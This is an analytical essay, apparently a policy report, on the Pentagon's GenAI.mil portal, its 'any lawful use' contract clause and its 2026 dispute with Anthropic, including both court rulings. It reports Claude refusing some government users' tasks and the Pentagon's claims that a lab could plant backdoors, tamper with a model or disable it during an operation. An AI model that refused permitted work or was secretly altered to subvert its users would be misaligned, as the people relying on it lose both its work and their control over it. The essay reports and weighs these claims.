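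Staff can now choose among three chatbots that handle the same sensitive data and do many of the same tasks. Lopez describes this in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". An officer can give the same draft to all three and return to whichever edits it best. The labs therefore have to keep competing for users after the Pentagon adds their chatbots, and officials can presumably see which model staff prefer before deciding what to buy next.

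An official told Vincent that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. Having several suppliers also strengthens the Pentagon's position in negotiations. If one lab rejects a term, the Pentagon can remove its model and staff can keep using the others, just as the portal kept growing without Claude.

Switching models is harder than it looks, because someone who has set up an agent for a routine task would probably have to rebuild it. Staff had created 100,000 agents by April 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026), when Gemini was the only frontier lab's model on the portal. ChatGPT's custom assistants and Grok's reusable "playbooks" will give their users similar reasons to stay. Google also got early access to useful data. According to CDAO, the Pentagon started with Gemini when it began connecting the portal to a library of more than 50,000 defense policy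 documents. The official who had warned at the launch about "stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into" may yet prove right, though the Pentagon would be locked into three suppliers instead of one.

A lab could win many of these users with a small, cheap model that writes good memos, so this competition differs from the race to train the most capable model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department lacked computing capacity and needed models of the right size for each task, Harper reported.

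### The 2026 letter

In April 2026 Google was negotiating a deal for classified work, which would extend the use of its models well beyond paperwork. On April 27 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse because AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). More than 600 people signed, including staff from DeepMind and the cloud business, according to an AFP report in The News, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). At least 20 were directors or vice presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

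The signers' main objection was that Google could not see what the military did with its models on networks cut off from the internet. It would have to trust the Pentagon not to use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic was already in that position with Claude Gov. The contracts released to The Intercept offer little reassurance. OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a section on "System Oversight", but all of it is redacted. Google's released documents have no such section, though the papers for its classified deal, which the government had not yet released, may contain one.

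The letter had no visible effect on the deal. The next day Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the agreement, which reportedly allowed use for "any lawful government purpose" (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Nolan judged that employees' leverage now looked limited.

The loss of the weapons pledge cannot fully explain why. The 2018 protesters had no such pledge to cite either, because Google wrote it in response to them. Competition probably explains more. The Maven protesters wanted Google to drop one contract, while the 2026 signers wanted it to stay out of a class of work that OpenAI had already agreed to do, so management could expect a competitor to take the business if Google refused.

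Other contractors continued Maven after the protest, and by September 2026 more than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of it. The protest kept Google out of the project for a time and led the company to make a public promise that lasted almost seven years.

### Google's choices and the Pentagon's

The Pentagon pays to use Gemini, which Google develops at its own expense. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) gave no price, but nothing suggests that Google needs the portal's revenue to train its models. Officials do not seem to have set Gemini's technical goals either. Google supplied a government edition of a commercial product. On the portal, the military has adapted to the labs' software at least as much as the labs have adapted to the military.

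Google set its own limits on the use of its AI in 2018 and removed them in 2025, before any known Pentagon demand that it do so. The Pentagon sets the rules for how its staff use the portal, which Michael compared to its rules for using a web browser. In the later classified deal, Google reportedly agreed to allow any lawful use.

Google refused to renew its Maven contract, yet the Pentagon later chose Gemini as the first model on its AI portal. Refusing in 2026 would have been riskier because competitors were ready to replace Google and the government had already punished Anthropic for keeping its usage limits.

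The portal sped up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, but Gemini was already on the market, and Google is not known to have trained or released a model sooner for Pentagon users. Officials do talk about a race. Michael said at the launch that there was "no prize for second place", and in September the Pentagon's top AI officer dismissed calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham. Google can infer from these remarks that the Pentagon will not ask it to slow down, but neither official ordered it to move faster.

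## The January 2026 AI strategy and the "any lawful use" clause

On January 9, 2026, a month after the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to adopt AI faster and to stop accepting AI companies' limits on lawful military use. The order was a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The department released two companion memoranda the same day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

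Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", and he mostly meant a race to use it. American companies were already improving their models quickly, and he wanted the armed forces to keep up with them and stay ahead of the country's adversaries.

### Seven projects

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should work. Each would have one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months.

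| Project | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | The military develops AI-driven simulations faster |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | The military turns technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
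| Project Grant | Intelligence | The military deters adversaries with changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | All three million personnel get commercial models, at every classification level |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | The department works out a standard way to build agents for administrative tasks |

Open Arsenal may be about quick changes to software or tactics, because the military cannot design, test and manufacture most weapons in hours, whatever AI it uses. Agent Network raises the most serious questions about lethal force, because it extends to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in an attack. GenAI.mil handled only unclassified work in January, but Hegseth's plan would also bring its models onto classified networks.

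Each military service, command and defense agency had 30 days to pick at least three more projects of its own. CDAO would rank them all by speed and impact. Commanders whose exercises made no serious use of AI could expect a review of their funding.

### Thirty days to deploy a new model

Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told CDAO to arrange with AI companies for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion for buying models.

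In practice, deployment took much longer than 30 days. ChatGPT, for example, reached GenAI.mil more than six months after the Pentagon announced it. Adding a new supplier presumably takes longer than updating an approved supplier's model, but both require tests, and 30 days leaves little time for them.

Hegseth included testing in his list of possible "blockers", along with security approvals, contracting rules and limits on data sharing. He wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive requirements that Congress had not written into law. Officials who refused CDAO's requests for data would have seven days to justify the refusal to the department's research chief. Hegseth also spoke of eliminating naysayers within the department, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI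 Development*.

The board cannot set aside an act of Congress. But many of the military's AI rules, including its directive on autonomous weapons, are department policies, and Hegseth did not exempt them from the board's power.

He also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend. If he meant that, he was accepting less reliable models to get them sooner.

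### What the labs still decide

Under the strategy, a lab that supplies the military has to prepare each new model for military use almost as soon as the public gets it, and let the military use it more widely. Its product must also have open interfaces, so that the Pentagon can replace it with a competitor's. Hegseth did not tell the labs to train models for particular missions, but he wanted developers to have much more of the military's data, which covers two decades of military and intelligence operations. That data would help labs or contractors tune models for military work.

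He came closest to setting a technical goal when he barred models with ideological "tuning" that interfered with objectively truthful answers. He also gave CDAO 90 days to create tests of "model objectivity", another primary criterion for purchases. As with the test datasets in the 2025 agreements, a lab that trains its models to do well on these tests could end up changing its public products too.

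Otherwise Hegseth left the labs to decide what to train and when. The 30-day period begins only when a lab chooses to release a model, so a lab can delay a release by six months without breaking any rule. He offered no money for training frontier models. The department would pay for more computing power for its own use and planned to take advantage of the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were putting into AI. A customer that always wants the newest model gives labs a reason to release often, but their commercial customers already gave them that reason.

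### One request under two sets of terms

Hegseth gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon did not publish the wording with the strategy, as LexBlog noted.

Suppose a data broker has collected phone locations from ordinary apps and sold them to the Pentagon. A military intelligence analyst asks a language model to find every phone that visited a foreign consulate in Chicago last year, work out where each one is located overnight, and match those addresses to names. Many of the visitors are Americans applying for travel visas.

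The Pentagon buys data of this general kind. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that the department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data, and asked whether it uses AI to analyze them. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it paid for phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to use the data.

If the usage policy bans mass surveillance of Americans, the lab can cite its contract to object to the consulate search, even if the search is legal. The two sides might argue over whether a search covering one consulate's visitors counts as "mass" surveillance. If the model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab may also be able to block the request.

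Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon only has to decide that the search is legal. The table applies four of the legal authorities cited in OpenAI's published contract language, as reported by Washington Technology.

| Legal authority | Would it stop the consulate search? |
|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Not on the government's reading. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that investigators generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but it did not rule on data that agencies buy |
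| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Probably not, because it mainly regulates wiretaps and other electronic surveillance, and the Pentagon would be buying records that already exist |
| Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence agencies | Only if the analyst has no authorized intelligence purpose or breaks the privacy procedures that the attorney general approves |
| Posse Comitatus Act | No, though it generally prevents soldiers from using the results to enforce domestic law |

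Other requests would face clearer limits. FISA generally requires a court order to listen to the visitors' phone calls. The Pentagon's intelligence rules forbid collecting information on Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, so an analyst could not run the same search on a protest march just to learn who attended.

Brokers sold location data long before language models existed, but matching thousands of phones to names took analysts a great deal of time. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI enables forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *All Lawful Use* reports that readers who researched national security law also concluded that the rules on domestic surveillance have wide loopholes.

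OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its AI for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that these qualifications add little, because the Pentagon decides what its operations require and could probably write the protocols itself. Repeating the law in the contract still has some value because, as Tillipman explained in Washington Technology, OpenAI could treat a violation of that law as a breach of contract, whereas it generally could not sue over someone else's Fourth Amendment rights.

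The clause may also conflict with a lab's technical safeguards. If a filter blocks a lawful request, the lab can cite its right to run the filter, while the Pentagon can cite its right to any lawful use. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording covers technical guardrails as well as contract terms. If so, the Pentagon would want the filter removed.

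### The case for the clause

The administration argues that elected leaders, not vendors, should decide how the military uses AI within the law. After Anthropic refused the clause, Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints.

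According to Defense One (2026), the clause holds AI to the same legal standard that the department uses for force in general, not a higher one. On this view, a software company should not forbid what a commander may lawfully order soldiers to do. Even Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use*, which criticizes the standard, grants that it might seem rational at first, since governments have legal duties to protect citizens' rights and exist to serve the public.

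Company rules also have practical drawbacks. GenAI.mil now offers chatbots from three labs, and if each lab applies its own usage policy, one might allow a task that another forbids. A lab's executives can also rewrite its public usage policy without notice, as OpenAI's did in January 2024, and voters cannot remove those executives.

This is a good argument against letting a company overrule a commander during an operation. It is weaker against a limit that both sides accept in advance, because the Pentagon can decline the contract and buy elsewhere. The argument also leaves out Congress, which is part of the elected government too. Under the clause, the Pentagon's lawyers will often interpret Congress's laws without any judge or legislator checking their answer.

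### Gaps in the law

Six Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026), including Mark Warner and Mark Kelly, criticized the strategy on March 25 in letters to companies including OpenAI, Amazon and xAI. They called it "conspicuously silent" on governance and said the Pentagon's insistence on any lawful use exposed American companies to legal uncertainty and reputational damage. They also gave a reason to distrust the Pentagon's reading of the law, writing that the department had routinely sidelined military lawyers during recent lethal operations in Latin America.

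Critics are mostly right that the strategy is silent on safeguards. Hegseth mentioned testing as an obstacle, and his passage on "responsible AI" does not mention legal review or human control of weapons. He left the department's existing rules on both in place, but told CDAO to bring its AI policies into line with the strategy.

The senators accepted that binding rules were ultimately Congress's responsibility, but thought companies could reasonably insist on safeguards in the meantime. They asked each company whether its contract required a person to supervise autonomous attacks, and whether engineers with security clearances could report misuse to managers who lacked clearances.

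The law restricts the Pentagon even less on weapons than on surveillance. Warren wrote that no law forbids it from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. In June 2026 Trump ordered it to do so within 90 days in a memorandum, NSPM-11, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The Pentagon could therefore, without a vote in Congress, allow uses that its rules now prohibit.

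NSPM-11 also prohibits unauthorized surveillance. Small Wars Journal called its prohibitions some of the clearest civil liberties commitments in US AI policy, but found no dedicated mechanism to oversee them. The prohibitions would not stop the consulate search if the government considered that search lawful and authorized it. Trump also made it harder for companies to resist. He backed a clause against disabling deployed systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. He also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

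### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls this approach "regulation by contract" because officials and individual companies set the rules for military AI in agreements that bind only themselves. The public may never read the terms, and the parties can change them quickly. OpenAI announced new surveillance terms within days of its February agreement, after a public backlash. In a dispute, the Pentagon decides on the spot what is lawful, and a company that disagrees may not get a ruling until months or years after the surveillance or strike.

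Tillipman's objection also applies to usage policies. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was also a private contract term, which the company could have given up without consulting the public. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions.

Contracts can still help carry out rules that legislators have made. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues for using purchasing to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements, because a buyer can influence a system's design before anyone uses it. Hegseth, however, used purchasing to remove companies' restrictions, a change Congress had not voted on.

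### Civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar clause for its own contracts in March 2026. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have licensed agencies to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The draft was more explicit about refusals than Hegseth's strategy, and would have barred a system from refusing a request because of the company's "discretionary policies". Companies would probably have had to switch off filters, but they would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have remained.

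After industry objected, GSA dropped the license in June and limited agencies to uses within the scope of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not list a return of the lawful-use license among the clause's changes. The clause overrides a company's conflicting terms of service, according to a law firm's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It also requires companies to tell the government within seven days if they materially weaken a model's safety guardrails, which Hegseth's strategy does not require.

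GSA took two rounds of public comments before settling on its clause, but Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's version by memorandum. A lab that disliked the Pentagon's version therefore had to object in its own contract negotiations, where the Pentagon could threaten to buy from a competitor.

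## The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause, and the government did much more than switch suppliers. Between February 24 and March 4, 2026, officials threatened to compel the company's cooperation, ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled against it in September.

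The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which draws on both sides' emails, internal memos and sworn statements. The parties agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about the government's motives.

### The talks over GenAI.mil

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction in its usage policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them (Lin does not list which) but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans had been in its terms with the Pentagon from the start.

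Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft contract wording from December 4 until March 4. Amodei argued mainly from the limits of the technology. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In January he wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the department operated. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

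Anthropic also had moral objections. It told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Even if a better model solved the reliability problem, those objections would remain, so the Pentagon had reason to expect Anthropic to want some limits permanently.

Michael's most practical complaint concerned a meeting on December 4. He later swore that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. He called this a demand for an approval role in military operations, while Lin called it an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions are fair, since the offer made the limits more flexible but a commander under attack may have no time for a phone call.

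The dispute gradually became public. In a January essay, Amodei called for a hard line against the abuse of AI within democracies. News reports quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise" but stayed courteous and kept exchanging drafts.

### Two threats

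Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were unsafe or insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

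Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court decided whether it would have allowed him to force the company to give up its contract terms. Doing so would have gone well beyond the act's usual purpose of getting federal orders filled first. Even without those terms, Claude would have refused some requests because Anthropic trains it to, and only retraining would have changed that. If officials had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude, they would have been directly deciding what a frontier lab builds.

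Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it. The threats make more sense as two ways of pressing for the same concession. An official could consistently value a product and distrust its maker, but an official who really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its models would be unlikely to force the company to keep supplying them.

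Amodei said in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### February 27

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

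A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between the military, which buys its cloud services, and Anthropic, whose Claude models run on Amazon's servers.

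Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration withdrew Claude from an AI service it runs for other agencies, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". A fear that Claude might fail in battle does not explain why the agency that regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had to stop using it.

### The Pentagon's reasons

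Michael then set out the Pentagon's formal case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, the first business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He wrote that the risk had grown during the talks. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, demanded an approval role, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". One of its executives had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

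Anthropic cannot reach a model that is running on a Pentagon system, so the government dropped the claim about interference during an operation. Instead, it argued in court that Anthropic might tamper with a future model before delivering it, which any lab that supplies a closed model could do.

Michael was also still negotiating the day after Hegseth signed the designation. On the morning of March 4, he sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He may have believed that an agreement would remove most of the danger, but the government later told Lin that it feared tampering regardless of its contractual rights. If that was its fear, accepting the clause would not have made Anthropic safe to use, and it is hard to see why Michael still wanted a deal.

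### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. Each statute required its own lawsuit, so the Washington case was not an appeal from Lin's rulings, as the law firm Jones Walker pointed out.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
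|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense law that Congress wrote in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Possible source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
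| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of government information technology |
| Warning to the company | The statute does not require one, though the Constitution may | The agency must give notice first, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Court | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require an agency to find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that it has no reasonable, less intrusive way to reduce the risk. But one law's terms, "adversary" and "subvert," describe an enemy, while the other's, "any person" and "manipulate," could describe an ordinary supplier that controls how its product works.

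### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She held that section 3252 deals with covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and a supplier does not become a potential adversary by insisting on contract terms.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the law. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but the Pentagon's records contained no discussion of such measures, and his letters to Congress omitted the explanation that the statute requires. The department's rules called for its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

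Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without criticizing it publicly. She was not persuaded. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years, and no official raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael cited its conduct in the press as one of his reasons for distrusting it.

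The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than Lin suggests. She stressed that the government acted the day after Amodei's public statement, but Hegseth had set that date two days before Amodei spoke. Anthropic might have received the same punishment on the same afternoon if it had refused privately. Officials' own written comments about Anthropic's publicity are better evidence.

Lin also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before punishing it. She thought the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company.

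The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose his ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote.

### The appeals court's ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under section 4713. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic then asked the Pentagon to withdraw its supply chain risk designation, but the department reaffirmed it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

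At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main problem was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that a department that distrusts a company can stop buying from it. Two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, seemed more worried about the model itself. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

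In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Judge Katsas wrote the September 25 majority opinion, and Judge Rao joined it. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks government users requested. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

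Lin had considered whether similar incidents suggested that Anthropic would commit sabotage, and found them harmless. The company had worked to fix the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that it did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The majority considered it enough that Claude might not do what the military wanted.

The difference comes largely from how the majority read section 4713. According to CCIA, Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, neither word requires bad intent, so a supplier could be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it.

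The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for favoring AI regulation. It held that the department had met its duty of fairness by notifying the company promptly and giving it a chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. Katsas stressed that judges owe the military more deference on national security.

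Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the passages CCIA quotes, she argued that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that under the majority's definition, any contractor able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the reverse of her position. The summary probably omits the word "not" by mistake.

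The majority has a real textual argument, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage", which suggests something more sinister than a license restriction. Henderson is also right that the majority's definition could reach widely, since every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests and most sell them with conditions. An agency must still find that exclusion is necessary, but judges who defer to the agency on national security will rarely reject that finding.

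The two rulings differ on the government's motives, but they cover different actions. The D.C. Circuit did not approve Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while other agencies may use Claude and contractors may deal with Anthropic in their other business.

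Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to rehear this one.

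### Claude in Iran and the Mythos talks

The government kept relying on Anthropic after calling it a danger. The military reportedly went on using Claude in the war with Iran after Trump had told agencies to stop. The phase-out allowed this. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the military acknowledged using AI in the war and said that people made the final decisions, but that acknowledgment does not establish what Claude in particular did.

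If Claude did help in the war, the Pentagon was depending in combat on a model that Michael had just called an unacceptable threat to national security. A reasonable explanation is that Claude was already part of the military's software, and removing it during a war might have been more dangerous than keeping it for a few months. But a six-month transition is harder to justify if the Pentagon suspects a supplier of sabotage than if it just finds the supplier difficult.

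The evidence about Mythos is firmer. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that selected organizations would use its new model, Mythos, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 for what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks about working together.

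Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. Lin's March order did not affect the exclusion under section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit had just refused to suspend.

As a tool for finding software flaws, Mythos may be less risky than a model that helps plan attacks, and officials may have decided they needed it. But Mythos would find the weak points of sensitive systems, and a hostile supplier could do great harm with that knowledge. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would share such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. The talks suggest that officials trusted Anthropic's technology more than they admitted in court.

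### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's best argument is the one it made for the clause, that elected leaders rather than software companies should decide how the military fights. If Claude refused an order in battle, Trump and Hegseth would have to answer for the result, while Anthropic would answer mainly to its investors.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a research group close to the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. This uncertainty is greater with AI than with most products. Officials can inspect a missile and test it against a specification, but they cannot fully predict how a model will apply the values its maker has taught it. Amodei has written that Anthropic's training gives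 Claude a character and values of its own, and the D.C. Circuit cited this in describing how the company restricts the model.

These arguments justify refusing to buy Claude. Thayer seems to accept that companies should have the same choice, writing that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". Anthropic did both, and had offered to help the Pentagon replace it. The arguments are a much weaker justification for cutting Anthropic off from civilian agencies or from private customers who also sell to the military.

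### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's strongest argument about its product is that nobody knows Claude's weaknesses better. If an aircraft maker warned that a plane was unsafe above a certain speed, the air force would not treat the warning as an attempt to command its pilots. The comparison fits autonomous weapons, which Anthropic thought Claude could not yet operate reliably, better than it fits surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly because Claude would be too effective and the law had not caught up.

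Anthropic's supporters were more concerned about what would happen to everyone else. The D.C. Circuit listed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the government. The supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and the American Civil Liberties Union. Some had no obvious sympathy for AI companies, and the breadth of the group suggests that many cared more about the government's methods than about Claude.

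Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief, in their personal capacities, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those best able to foresee catastrophic misuse. That would be a serious loss for the Pentagon too, because it had asked the labs in 2025 to forecast the dangers of their models. Engineers who fear for their employer's contracts have a reason to withhold such warnings.

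The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a group that favors free markets, argued that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions on matters outside its own contracts. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. They feared that the government could treat them the same way without findings or fair process.

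The briefs came from parties with their own interests, since contractors naturally want more power over their terms. But Anthropic had evidence that the fear was real. More than 100 of its business customers had contacted it in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute.

### Declining to buy and punishing a refusal

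Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, and her orders never required it to use Claude. If the Pentagon had let the contract end and chosen another lab, Anthropic would have lost a sale, as companies do when negotiations fail.

Keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon is a harder case. A department that doesn't trust a model gains little by canceling its own contract if Palantir's software still uses the same model. The government made this argument to Lin, who answered that Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum and that ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to cover subcontractors. A narrow instruction to contractors not to use Claude in their Pentagon work could still have been a legitimate choice about what the Pentagon buys.

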